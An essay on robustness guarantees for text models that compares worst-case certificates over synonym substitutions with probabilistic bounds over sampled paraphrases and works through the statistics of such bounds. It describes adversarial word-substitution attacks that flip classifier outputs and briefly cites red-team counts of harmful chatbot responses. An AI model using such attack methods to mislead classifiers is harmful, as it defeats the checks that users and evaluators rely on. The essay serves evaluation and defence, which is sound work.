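# Guarantees over sampled paraphrases as an alternative to worst-case robustness for text

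## What does a worst-case guarantee for text promise, and why look for another kind?

A model that reads text can change its behaviour when someone rewords the input without changing its meaning. Robustness research tries to establish how far this can be ruled out, usually through a worst-case guarantee, a claim that the model behaves correctly on every altered input in a defined set. Researchers took the idea from image recognition, where the set can simply be all images in which no pixel has changed by more than a small fixed amount. Sentences have no such obvious measure of distance, so some researchers sample paraphrases by a stated procedure and bound the probability that a sampled paraphrase makes the model fail. Paraphrases here are rewordings intended to keep the meaning, and so the correct response, the same.

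Consider a film review containing the words "I've finally found a movie worse than". A sentiment classifier, which labels reviews as positive or negative, correctly called it negative. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, report that the same classifier called the review positive once "found" became "discovered". Write $x$ for the original review, $f$ for the model, $y$ for the correct label and $S(x)$ for the perturbation set, the collection of altered inputs that the guarantee has to cover. The worst-case claim is then

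$$\text{for every } x' \in S(x): \quad f(x') = y.$$

A worst-case guarantee can use any checkable property in place of the label. If someone asks a chatbot "Are you a robot?", the property might be that the chatbot admits to being a machine. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) use this case in *NLP Verification* because proposed laws would require such disclosure, and because people can ask the question in a nearly unlimited number of ways, such as "Am I speaking with a person?" The guarantee is false if the property fails for even one member of $S(x)$.

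### Filling the set with synonyms

Most work builds $S(x)$ from word substitutions. Each word gets a short list of permitted replacements, and $S(x)$ contains every sentence formed by keeping or replacing the word at each position. Jia and colleagues took up to eight neighbours of each word in a space of word vectors (lists of numbers that place words of similar use close together), with antonyms pushed apart. They then discarded replacements that made the text too improbable under a language model.

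A definition like this also fixes most of the threat model, which specifies what an adversary may change, what they know and how many attempts they get. Here the adversary has full knowledge of the model and unlimited attempts. They may swap any or all of the words for listed alternatives, but may not add, delete or reorder words.

Even these rules allow a very large number of variants. A 20-word sentence with five options per word has $5^{20}$ variants, about 95 trillion, and a program that checked a million per second would need three years to get through them. For the film reviews that Jia and colleagues used, the median number of variants was $10^{31}$ and the maximum was $10^{271}$. A certificate therefore requires reasoning about the whole set without checking each variant.

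Jia and colleagues used interval bound propagation to prove that a model would label a review correctly under every allowed combination of word substitutions. They drew a box around the vectors of each word's options, computed the range of values that each layer of the network could produce from that box, and checked whether any output in the final range would give the wrong label. For 74.2% of the test reviews, their best model was provably right on every variant, though training for this lowered its accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%. The ranges widen with every layer, and according to *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022), they become too loose to use on BERT, a much deeper language model.

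### Certifying by vote

Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, avoided the problem with a method that only needs the model's outputs. It works roughly as follows.

1. Each word gets another, wider list of up to 100 related words.
2. A program makes 5,000 copies of the sentence, replacing every word in each copy with a random entry from its wide list (which may include the word itself). The classifier labels all the copies, and the most common label wins.
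3. Suppose an adversary now submits $x'$, with synonyms swapped in. Synonyms have nearly the same wide lists, so the random copies of $x'$ come from nearly the same pool as the random copies of $x$. The vote cannot move far, whichever $x'$ the adversary picked.

The size of that movement has an exact bound. For word $i$, let $q_i$ be the smallest fraction of its wide list that it shares with the list of any of its synonyms. If the adversary may change every word, no label's share of the vote can shift by more than

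$$q_X = 1 - \prod_i q_i,$$

so the winning label is safe against the whole of $S(x)$ when it leads the runner-up by more than $2q_X$. With 20 words and 99% overlap on each, $q_X$ is about 0.18 and the required lead about 0.36. Using 5,000 random copies in place of all possible ones adds an allowance of roughly 0.05 for two labels at 99% confidence, so a vote of 71 to 29 earns the certificate. With 95% overlap the required lead is greater than 1, and no vote can earn it.

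On the film reviews, an attack program cut the accuracy of ordinary BERT from 91% to 20.1%. With BERT inside their voting scheme, SAFER, Ye and colleagues certified 87.35% of the reviews against every combination of listed swaps. The certificate applies to the voting scheme, not to BERT alone. The wide lists also have drawbacks. They link barely related words, and *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* shows that SAFER's clean accuracy falls from 96% to 82% in exchange for robustness.

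SAFER gives a worst-case guarantee, although its use of random sentences makes it easy to mistake for the probabilistic alternative. It uses the random copies to prove something about every member of $S(x)$. The proof doesn't require these copies to be sentences that a user might send, and many of them would read as nonsense.

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to large language models that are available only through a paid interface. A language model first strips the input down to its most informative words. The method then generates 1,000 variants by synonym substitution, groups them by similarity of meaning, and takes the vote within the largest group, on the reasoning that faithful variants cluster together while odd ones scatter. The output is a certified radius, the number of words that an adversary can change without changing the voted answer. With ChatGPT-3.5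 as the model, the average radius was 1.58 words on short film-review sentences, 3.51 on news items and 1.16 on school mathematics problems. An older method that blanks out words at random reached 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80, so *CluCERT* improved the average radius by less than one word on each.

There are also two reasons to discount these radii somewhat. First, they count changes to the stripped-down text, not the text the user typed. Second, the bound contains a factor for how often an altered word changes the model's answer when the random replacement leaves that word in place. The appendix to the preprint *CluCERT* (2025) replaces the worst possible value of this factor with an estimate from the original sentence. This estimate assumes that the model's prediction is roughly independent of whether an altered word stays in, but an adversary who picks the words has an incentive to break that assumption.

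### Too narrow, or without an edge

No series of one-for-one word swaps turns "Are you a robot?" into "Am I speaking with a person?", so a certificate over synonym sets does not cover the second question. Casadio and colleagues tabulate sixteen earlier verification methods, none of which covers the rewording of a whole sentence. Twelve cover changes to characters or words, and four cover small regions around word vectors. Newer work often has the same limitation. In *S-GBT*, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) tighten the certificates for two older types of network, but again only over word substitutions. An early paper, *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019), describes consistency under any meaning-preserving change as the ideal specification, but verifies only swaps of characters and synonyms.

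The synonym sets also include many words that are not synonyms in context. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined 26,600 swaps by an attack that takes its replacements from WordNet, a lexical database. Only 20.2% matched the sense that the word had in its sentence. For example, "urge" is a synonym of "recommend" in one sense, but it cannot replace "recommend" in a film review that says "I highly recommend it". Chiang and Lee also found that, in the kind of vector space that Jia and colleagues and SAFER used, on average only about one of a word's 30 neighbours was a WordNet synonym in any sense. The share of fair replacements is probably somewhat higher, because WordNet is a strict standard and may not list them all. But human raters in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*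 (2021) also tended to disagree that the substituted words preserved the meaning.

A model that changes its answer when a word is replaced by a bad "synonym" may be right to do so. Wang and colleagues open with a sentence calling an airline's response to delays "thoughtful". A language model labels the sentence positive, but changes the label to mixed when "polite" replaces "thoughtful". They present this as a failure, but many readers would also consider "polite" weaker praise.

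One could instead let $S(x)$ be all sentences with the same meaning as $x$. This is the set people care about, but nobody can say exactly where it ends. In *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026), three annotators judged 328 pairs of original and paraphrased instructions. A majority judged that the meaning was kept in 98.8% of the pairs, but all three agreed on this for only 88.1%. Majority vote and unanimity are both reasonable rules, yet even in a dataset built for the purpose, more than one pair in ten passes the first and fails the second. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) proposes a cut-off at an average rating of 4 on a 5-point scale of agreement, which is sensible but still a convention. Fluency complicates the definition further. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026)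 gives its validators the example "On Tuesday, committee voted approval to budget", which keeps the meaning of the original but is not natural English. Whether a guarantee should cover such a sentence depends on who is expected to write to the model.

Geometric regions in an embedding space, where each sentence is a point, do not reliably capture a sentence's paraphrases. Casadio and colleagues tested small cubes around sentences from the "Are you a robot?" data. A suitably trained network passed verification on 98.22% of the smallest cubes, but those cubes contained just 1.95% of a large pool of new rewordings. Cubes ten times as wide contained 38.47% of the pool, but the network passed verification on at most 18.46% of them. Boxes fitted around actual rewordings did better than the wider cubes, containing 47.67% of the pool with 45.12% of the boxes verified. But any mistakes in those rewordings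 carry over into the boxes. For example, a language model asked to rephrase a message that ended by asking whether the other party was human produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is a different question. A proof over a set containing that sentence can be formally valid and still certify the wrong behaviour.

### Three failures in a thousand

Suppose the boundary problem were solved and some question had exactly 1,000 acceptable paraphrases. If the chatbot answers 997 of them properly and fails on 3, the worst-case claim is false. It would be just as false with 500 failures, or with a single failure on a wording that no one will ever type. Some of the errors that Jia and colleagues found are on contrived wordings. In one review, the attack program changed 15 words, including turning "looked very cheesy" into "seemed supremely dorky", before the classifier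 misclassified it. Under the worst-case claim, an error on that variant counts as much as an error on one that replaces "found" with "discovered".

If one of the 1,000 paraphrases is drawn uniformly at random, it is safe with probability 99.7%. This probability distinguishes the chatbot from the one with 500 failures. It is also less sensitive than a worst-case claim to disagreement about what counts as a paraphrase. Suppose only one paraphrase causes a failure, and two of three annotators accept it as a paraphrase. The worst-case claim is false if a majority is enough to include it in the set, but true if the annotators must be unanimous. Switching from the first rule to the second changes the probability of drawing a safe paraphrase only from 99.9% to 100%.

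The safety figure depends on how the paraphrases are drawn. If the drawing procedure produced the three bad wordings 10% of the time, the same chatbot would be 90% safe, and if it never produced them the figure would be 100%. A distributional guarantee therefore has to specify its paraphrase sampler, which consists of the generator, its instructions and settings, and the filters that reject candidates. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) describes one such filter, which keeps a paraphrase only if every checking model accepts it as equivalent to the original. In a check by human annotators, agreement was above 92% on all four datasets. The guarantee also has to specify a judge, the person, rule or model that decides whether an output counts as a failure. The judge can be a simple comparison for a sentiment label, but for the chatbot it has to decide whether "I'm an assistant here to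 help" counts as admitting to being a machine.

The great advantage of worst-case analysis is that it needs no sampler. *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)* (Roughgarden, 2020) argues that a good worst-case guarantee relieves users of having to understand which inputs matter in their application. Its drawback is that it can be too pessimistic. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for optimising under linear constraints, takes exponential time on contrived problems but routinely solves real ones with millions of variables. Roughgarden likens the implicit model of data to Murphy's Law, with the input chosen to defeat the algorithm, and considers this rather paranoid outside security. The model is right for security because someone may in fact be choosing the wording to cause a failure.

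A sound worst-case certificate for text holds for every input in $S(x)$, no matter who sends it or why. With synonym sets, it is hard to ensure that an attacker's input lies in $S(x)$. Bouri and colleagues point out that many certified defences assume access to the attacker's synonym list, which is often unrealistic. An attacker using a different list can send a sentence outside $S(x)$, which the certificate doesn't cover.

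## What exactly does a guarantee over sampled paraphrases claim?

A guarantee over sampled paraphrases limits one number, the failure rate. Take an input $x$, such as the question "Are you a robot?", and write $D_x$ for the distribution of texts that the paraphrase sampler produces from it. The model's failure rate on $x$ is

$$p(x) = \Pr_{x' \sim D_x}[\text{the model fails on } x'].$$

For the chatbot that fails on 3 of 1,000 equally likely paraphrases, $p(x)$ is 0.003. Testers usually can't list everything a sampler might produce, so they draw some paraphrases, count the failures and compute an upper bound on $p(x)$. The result has the form "with confidence $1-\delta$, $p(x) \le \varepsilon$".

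In that claim, $\varepsilon$ limits the chance that the next paraphrase causes a failure, and $\delta$ limits the chance that an easy sample made the reported bound too low. With $\varepsilon = 1\%$ and $\delta = 5\%$, the model may fail on up to one paraphrase in a hundred, and the test gives a false bound at most one time in twenty. Lowering either number requires testing more paraphrases.

### From images to text

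The idea comes from work on image classifiers and aircraft collision avoidance. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) objected that formal verification does not distinguish rare failures from common ones, and that proving there are no failures often takes too much computation for a large network. They proposed estimating the probability of a violation instead. This requires a network, a test for whether the network violates a given property, and a distribution of inputs, which they call an "input model". For text, the paraphrase sampler defines this distribution.

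They also argued that most applications tolerate some risk. A carmaker will almost certainly never have a perfectly robust classifier for objects in the road, but it still has to decide whether its classifier is safe enough to deploy.

Webb and colleagues treat a failure probability of exactly zero as equivalent to classical verification. For text, this holds only over the wordings that the sampler can produce. If $p(x) = 0$, the model succeeds on all of those, but other wordings remain untested. One failure in the sample disproves the worst-case claim, but a finite sample without failures supports only a statistical bound on $p(x)$ and cannot show that it is exactly zero.

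Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, bounded a similar probability without sampling. Existing verifiers could enclose a network's margin (the score of its predicted class minus that of a rival class) between two linear functions of the pixels. If the pixel noise follows a known distribution, one can calculate the probability that the lower function stays above zero, and the true margin stays above zero at least as often. Requiring 99.99% probability instead of certainty raised the certifiable noise level by up to 78.9% for small networks and 32.8% for large ones. They call the 99.99% a confidence level, but it corresponds to $1-\varepsilon$. There is no $\delta$ because they drew no sample. The calculation requires the network's weights and a noise distribution with a convenient formula. The distribution of paraphrases written by a language model has no such formula, so guarantees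 for them rely on sampling.

By 2025 there was enough of this work for a survey. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, sets four kinds of robustness question side by side:

1. Does any input in the permitted region make the model fail?
2. How large can the region become before it contains a failure?
3. Which input in the region causes the largest error?
4. If a stated random process alters the input, how probable is a failure?

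The first three questions concern the worst case, and only the fourth concerns $p(x)$. Zhao puts randomised smoothing, the family of voting methods that includes SAFER, under the second question even though it uses random copies of the input.

Only one of the fifteen entries in Zhao's table of methods deals with text prompts. *ProTIP* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) tests models that turn text into images by introducing random typing errors into, for example, 10% of a prompt's words, so that "A white dog" becomes "A white daog". A filter then rejects altered prompts whose meaning seems to have changed too much, because one letter can turn a red ball into a red bell. *ProTIP*'s target has the form given above, a minimum probability of success at a stated confidence, but its experiments use misspellings rather than rewordings.

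Later work studies language models, but does not always test paraphrases. In *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) derive certificates for single prompts and for populations of prompts, and test them on changes of layout, invisible characters, markup and typing errors. The definition of $p(x)$ also applies to paraphrases, since it only requires a way to draw $x'$ and a judge to decide whether the model failed.

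### Two models with the same average

An evaluation normally covers many questions, each with its own $p(x)$. There are several ways to combine them.

- The average failure rate is $\bar p = \mathbb{E}_x[p(x)]$, with $x$ drawn from some collection of questions. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, introduced this version for whole networks.
- The share within tolerance is the proportion of questions with $p(x) \le \rho$. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, use it as their main measure.
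- The all-$k$ share is the proportion of questions on which the model succeeds for all $k$ sampled paraphrases. If the sampler draws them independently, its expected value is $\mathbb{E}_x[(1-p(x))^k]$.
- Tail measures describe the worst questions. A quantile might be the failure rate that only the worst 5% of questions exceed. Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, is the mean failure rate within that worst 5%.

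Two hypothetical models are each tested on paraphrases of 100 questions. Model A fails on 5% of the paraphrases of every question. Model B fails on every paraphrase of 5 questions and never fails on the other 95. Both succeed 95% of the time on average.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 5% | 5% |
| Questions with a failure rate of at most 1% | 0% | 95% |
| Questions with a failure rate of at most 10% | 100% | 95% |
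| Questions on which all ten sampled paraphrases succeed | about 60% | 95% |
| Mean failure rate in the worst 5% of questions | 5% | 100% |

The 60% is $0.95^{10}$. With a hundred paraphrases per question, A's figure would drop to 0.6% while B's stayed at 95%, so an all-$k$ share can't be interpreted without its $k$. *Same Question, Different Answers* uses a measure of this type, called reliable capability, that also requires a correct answer to the original wording. The number of paraphrases can differ between questions, and the measure is stricter for questions that have more.

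A and B are in fact the two extremes. For any model with average failure rate $\bar p$,

$$(1-\bar p)^k \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_x[(1-p(x))^k] \;\le\; 1-\bar p.$$

The expected figure equals the left side when failures are spread evenly over the questions and the right side when they are concentrated in a few. Given an average failure rate of 5% alone, the expected ten-paraphrase figure could be anywhere between 60% and 95%.

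The ranking of real networks also depends on the measure. Robey and colleagues added random noise to small photographs and compared, among others, an ordinary network with one trained on adversarially altered images. The ordinary network was correct more often on average, at 91.31% against 84.65%, but it met the 1% tolerance on fewer photographs, at 79.17% against 82.85%.

Robey and colleagues also apply the tail measures within a single input, using a graded loss that records how wrong each output is. With a pass-or-fail loss, these measures add little to $p(x)$. The quantile shows only whether $p(x)$ exceeds the tolerance, and the mean loss over the worst share $\alpha$ of paraphrases is $\min(1, p(x)/\alpha)$. For example, if 3% of paraphrases fail, 60% of the worst 5% are failures.

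Which measure to use depends on who bears the failures. The average suits a company whose users each ask one question, if all errors harm the company about equally. A and B are then equally good for it. The models differ more for users, because someone who gets a bad answer from A can rephrase the question and will probably get a good one, while someone with one of B's five bad questions will fail however they phrase it. But B's developers can find those five questions and fix the answers or have the model decline to answer, whereas A has no particular bad questions to fix.

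Wang and colleagues defend the average with a medical example. One network is robust to every permitted change on 80% of scans but often misclassifies the rest under random noise, while another withstands 95% of random perturbations overall. They prefer the second, which seems right if its remaining failures are scattered. But the average would be the same if those failures all occurred on scans from one hospital's equipment. The share within tolerance or a tail measure would reveal that concentration, so these measures suit medicine and other settings where an input can represent a group of people.

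The all-$k$ share fits cases where a single failure in $k$ attempts spoils the result. If ten clerks each ask a model the same policy question in their own words, and the office needs all ten to give customers the correct rule, then $k$ should be ten. For a chatbot that is legally required to admit that it is a machine, the failure rate on that one question matters by itself, however well the chatbot does on others.

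The average also takes the fewest samples to estimate. Wang and colleagues found that a single random perturbation per input was often enough, because errors in the individual estimates cancel over a large dataset. But with only one paraphrase per question, A and B would look the same, since each would get about 95 of the 100 right. The other measures require several sampled paraphrases of each question.

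### What the probability averages over

A failure in such a test can come from the question, the paraphrase or the decoding, which is the often random process by which a model picks each next word. Let $r(x')$ be the probability that one run of the model fails on the exact text $x'$. If testers run each paraphrase once, $p(x)$ is the average of $r(x')$ over paraphrases.

Another model, C, fails on 5% of runs for every wording of every question, including the original. It has the same average failure rate as A, 5%, and the same ten-paraphrase figure, 60%, but its failures don't depend on the wording. If A decodes deterministically, resubmitting identical text will distinguish the two models, because a paraphrase that fails on A will fail every time, while one that fails on C will usually succeed on the next run.

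Write $Z = 1$ for a failure and $Z = 0$ for a success. The law of total variance then splits the variation in $Z$ into three parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Z) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_x[p(x)]}_{\text{questions}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_{x' \mid x}[r(x')]\big]}_{\text{paraphrases}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x,x'}\big[r(x')(1-r(x'))\big]}_{\text{decoding}}.$$

The total is $0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.0475$ for all three models. It comes entirely from paraphrases for model A, from questions for model B and from decoding for model C.

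*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses a two-part version, separating the choice of question from repeated answers to it. *Brittlebench* (2026) also separates changes to the prompt, but assumes that decoding noise is negligible at a temperature of 0, where the model nearly always takes its most probable next word. Any remaining noise would be counted in the prompt component, so the paper presents that component as an upper bound on the effect of wording.

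This caution is justified. In *ReasonBENCH* (2025), results from reasoning systems still varied between runs at temperature 0. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), repeated sampling from the same model accounted for 10% to 34% of the variance in outputs. That study tested creative idea generation, where variety is welcome, so the share may well be smaller for factual questions. A tester who runs each wording only once cannot measure this share.

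An evaluation can average over decoding by running each paraphrase once at the product's settings, so that the bound applies to what a user would experience. *Same Question, Different Answers* instead uses deterministic decoding to isolate the effect of wording, which makes the result harder to apply to a product that runs at a higher temperature. Zhang and colleagues build decoding into the definition of failure. They generate a set of images from each misspelled prompt and test whether these match the original prompt significantly worse than images generated from the original prompt. Under a rule like this, C's failure rate would be close to zero, because its outputs are equally unreliable for every wording. A user who asks C once still faces a 5% chance of a bad answer, so the claim needs to include the rule used.

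A claim about 100 listed questions involves no random choice of questions, but extending it to future questions treats those 100 as a sample. The sample may be unrepresentative, and drawing more paraphrases of each question does not reduce that risk. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, define a claim of this wider type, which requires a network to be robust with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ over the distribution of real inputs.

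A complete statement might read: "With 95% confidence, if we draw a question at random from this support log, reword it once with this sampler and run the model once at its deployed settings, the chance that this judge finds a failure is at most 6%." This chance is an average over questions, rewordings and model runs, and A, B and C all satisfy the statement. A different claim is that each of these 100 questions has a failure rate of at most 10%, which A and C satisfy but B does not.

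Some choices are held fixed rather than averaged over. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats the question, prompt variant and repetition as random, so that more data reduces their influence, but treats the temperature, model and scoring method as fixed. If the judge is lenient, scoring more paraphrases makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias from that leniency. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) ties its guarantee to a particular generating model, decoding set-up, system prompt (the standing instructions to the model) and distribution of prompts, so changing any of these requires a new calculation.

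The claim also depends on which part of the prompt varies. *Lumos* (2025), a system for writing such specifications, includes an earlier test for social bias that places the same random prefix before prompts differing only in, say, the gender of the person mentioned. The test doesn't paraphrase the prompts themselves, so its bound covers random prefixes, not paraphrases.

### The same answer or the right answer

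So far "failure" could mean either of two things. The model may change its answer, which is a flip, or it may give a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues write $c(x)$ for the correct label of $x$ and distinguish three definitions:

- the prediction changes: $f(x') \ne f(x)$;
- the prediction differs from the original's correct label: $f(x') \ne c(x)$;
- the prediction differs from the altered input's own correct label: $f(x') \ne c(x')$.

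The first definition measures consistency, and the other two measure correctness. A network that always gives the same wrong answer passes the first test, which is why Wang and colleagues chose the second for their average. For a faithful paraphrase $c(x') = c(x)$, so the second and third agree. They can differ when the sampler changes the meaning of the input. If it turns a question about being human into one about enjoying conversation, a model that answers the new question correctly may still count as failing under the first two definitions.

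A model's consistency can differ widely from its accuracy. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly in every wording and gives the same wrong answer to every wording of the other 20. Its consistency rate is 100% and its accuracy is 80%. Another model might also answer 80 of the original questions correctly, but after rewording get 10 of those wrong and 10 of the other 20 right. Its accuracy is still 80%, but 20% of its answers have flipped, half of them from wrong to right.

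The literature does not reliably distinguish agreement with the model's original answer from agreement with the true label. Zhao credits Wang and colleagues with the average over inputs, but defines it as agreement with the original answer, the version Wang and colleagues had rejected. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026), by Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, makes the opposite change. It takes its measure from Webb and colleagues, whose image example compares predictions with the network's original prediction, but defines it using the true label. The two definitions coincide when the original answer is correct, so the difference matters most for models that are often wrong.

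Whether a model counts as consistent also depends on how its answers are labelled. Suppose the answer to a sum is 14, and a model gives 12 for one wording and 15 for another. A judge that records only "correct" or "incorrect" will count the model as consistent, because both answers are wrong. *Same Question, Different Answers* therefore scores mathematics both ways, once with those two labels and once with each wrong number as a separate answer.

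In *RoMA*, Levy and Katz (2021) count an image as misclassified only if the network's confidence in the wrong label exceeds a threshold, because they reason that a safety-critical system should warn its operator when confidence is low. With the threshold at 60%, one of their images has a robustness score of 95.91%. Based on the mean and spread they report for that image, lowering the threshold to 50% would reduce the score to about 51%, with the same network and random noise.

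A company can measure consistency on real questions without an answer key. It also suits cases where equal treatment matters and the right verdict is open to dispute, such as when two applicants describe the same circumstances in different words. For factual questions with known answers, correctness is the better choice, and testers can reuse the original question's answer for every faithful paraphrase.

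## How many sampled paraphrases does a bound need?

Suppose a tester draws $n$ paraphrases of "Are you a robot?" independently from a sampler, and the chatbot admits to being a machine every time. If its failure rate is $p$, each draw passes with probability $1-p$, and all $n$ pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. A chatbot that fails on 1% of paraphrases would get through 299 draws without a failure only 4.95% of the time, and a worse one would do so less often. After 299 passes, the tester can therefore state with 95% confidence that $p$ is at most 1%. Setting $(1-p)^n$ equal to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives the general bound

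$$p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n},$$

which is close to $3/n$ once $n$ exceeds about 50.

| Upper bound on $p$ (95% confidence) | Draws, no failures | Draws, one failure | Draws under Hoeffding's inequality, no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 600 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 14,979 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 1,497,867 |

A bound ten times lower takes about ten times as many draws. Raising the confidence level adds fewer draws. Going from 95% to 99% confidence in a 1% bound increases the number from 299 to 459.

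The formula doesn't depend on the size of the model or the number of possible paraphrases. For one of Jia and colleagues' film reviews, with perhaps $10^{31}$ variants, 299 random draws support the same bound as 299 draws from a pool of a thousand. A larger model takes more compute per run but doesn't need more runs. This is because the bound concerns only the share of draws that fail, and the tester learns nothing about which untested wordings would fail.

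### When some draws fail

A test with failures can still produce a bound. The usual method is the Clopper-Pearson interval, which dates from 1934. If $k$ of the $n$ draws fail, the upper limit is the value of $p$ at which $k$ or fewer failures would occur exactly 5% of the time:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i} = 0.05.$$

With $k=0$ this reduces to the earlier formula. Three failures in 300 draws give an observed rate of 1% and an upper limit of about 2.6%. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-sided version, which divides the 5% between an upper and a lower limit. This raises the number of passing draws needed for a 1% upper bound to 368, even for someone who doesn't need the lower limit.

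Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler bound, where $\hat p$ is the observed failure rate:

$$p \le \hat p + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{2n}}.$$

With 300 draws, Hoeffding's inequality adds 7.1 percentage points to the observed failure rate, whether the model failed on none of them or on half. Clopper-Pearson is tighter because it accounts for how little counts of rare events vary. Hoeffding's inequality is still useful for graded scores, since it holds for any quantity between 0 and 1.

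The usual method of adding a multiple of the standard error doesn't work when no draw fails, because the estimated standard error is then zero and the bound is 0% after any number of draws. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, also warn against a better approximation, the Agresti-Coull interval, but their example does not support the warning. After 2 failures in 30 draws, the interval has a lower limit of 1.53%, which they interpret as support for a failure rate below 1%. A lower limit above 1% is evidence that the rate is above 1%, and an exact test in that direction leads to the same conclusion. For 299 draws without a failure, Agresti-Coull gives an upper limit of 1.08%, slightly more cautious than the exact figure.

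Mu and Lim's criticism of relying on the observed rate alone is stronger. Robey and colleagues counted the photographs with a failure rate of at most 1%, and according to Mu and Lim they used 100 random perturbations per photograph. A photograph with a true failure rate of 3% would have nearly a one in five chance of failing at most once in 100 draws, and so of being wrongly counted as within tolerance. Such errors partly cancel when two networks are compared, but the check doesn't certify any single photograph.

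### Draws that influence one another

These calculations assume that the draws are independent and come from the same distribution. Repeated texts do not necessarily violate this. If the sampler returns "Are you a bot?" in 40% of independent calls, that sentence should make up about 40% of the sample, and a tester who deletes the repeats is no longer sampling from $D_x$. Near-duplicates violate independence when the tester derives them from one another. Suppose a tester draws 30 paraphrases and makes ten light edits of each, for 300 texts. If all the edits of a paraphrase pass or fail together, the 300 texts count as only 30 draws, and the bound is 9.5% instead of 1%.

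Many testers ask a language model for a list of paraphrases, such as ten in one reply. The model conditions each item on the earlier ones and tends to avoid repeating itself, so the tenth item has a different distribution from the first. The list may well be more varied than ten separate draws, but the binomial formula doesn't apply to it. Testers can instead request each paraphrase in a fresh call, or request many lists and keep one randomly chosen item from each.

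Stopping when the result looks good also invalidates the bound. Suppose a tester wants to certify a failure rate below 1%. They stop after 299 draws if there are no failures. Otherwise they continue to 473 and accept one failure, or failing that, continue to 628 and accept two. Each rule is valid by itself at 95% confidence, but a model with a failure rate of 1% has a 9.3% chance of passing at one of the three points, nearly double the intended 5%. With no limit on the number of checks, the model would eventually pass.

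The simplest remedy is to fix $n$ in advance. A tester who wants to check the results three times can allot a third of the 5% error rate to each check, which raises the first requirement from 299 to 408 draws. Anytime-valid methods control the error rate however often the tester checks. *SCARCE* (2026) combines their mathematics with a method for estimating rare failures.

### A thousand answers worth 182

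Testers often reach a large $n$ by pooling results across questions. Suppose a tester draws 100 questions from a support log, tests ten paraphrases of each and sees no failures. If the claim concerns only those 100 questions, the 1,000 passes bound their average failure rate at 0.3%, even if some questions are harder than others. But if the claim concerns future questions from the same log, the ten results for each question are not independent.

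The standard correction, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies to families of paraphrased prompts, divides the number of results by the design effect

$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

Here $m$ is the number of paraphrases per question, and $\rho$ is the correlation between two results for the same question. This correlation equals the share of the total variance that comes from differences between questions, so $\rho$ is 0 for model A, whose failures are spread evenly, and 1 for model B, which fails on every wording of five questions. With ten paraphrases and $\rho = 0.5$, the design effect is 5.5, and the 1,000 results carry as much information about the average as $1000/5.5 \approx 182$ independent draws.

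Testing 100 paraphrases of each question instead of ten would raise this figure only to 198, and more paraphrases could never raise it above 200. Using the original 1,000 runs to test 1,000 different questions, with one paraphrase each, would raise it to 1,000.

The number 182 describes the precision of an average and doesn't automatically give a valid bound. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calls its use in a binomial formula a first-order heuristic. If none of the thousand results is a failure, they also contain no information about $\rho$. Assuming $\rho = 0.5$ would give a bound of 1.6%. A strict alternative counts each question as a single draw that passes only if all ten paraphrases pass. The chance that a new question produces at least one failure in ten paraphrases is then at most 2.95%, and the average failure rate cannot be higher than that chance.

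When there are failures, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate the correlation from the data but need a fairly large number of questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) simulated small clustered tests, and only a Bayesian model that included the clusters achieved the stated coverage at every sample size.

Some published results allow none of these corrections. The model card for Anthropic's Claude 2 reports that the model gave a response more harmful than a fixed refusal on four of 328 prompts, and that for one of those four, about half of the sampled responses were affected. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* points out that users receive responses, and that a count of prompts is not enough to calculate the failure rate per response.

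Some claims concern each question separately. Ten passing draws for a single question show, with 95% confidence, only that its failure rate is at most 26%. To state with 95% confidence that all 100 questions have failure rates of at most 10%, a tester can split the 5% chance of error evenly among them. This takes 73 passing draws per question, or 7,300 in total.

### A judge that makes mistakes

So far every verdict has been correct. Let $t$ be the share of real failures that the judge flags and $f$ the share of good outputs that it flags by mistake. The observed rate of flags is then

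$$p_{\text{flagged}} = f + (t-f)\,p.$$

If $f$ is 2%, a model that never fails will still appear to fail 2% of the time. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by estimating $t$ and $f$ on a small set of human-labelled outputs, then requires a lower flag rate to allow for error in those estimates.

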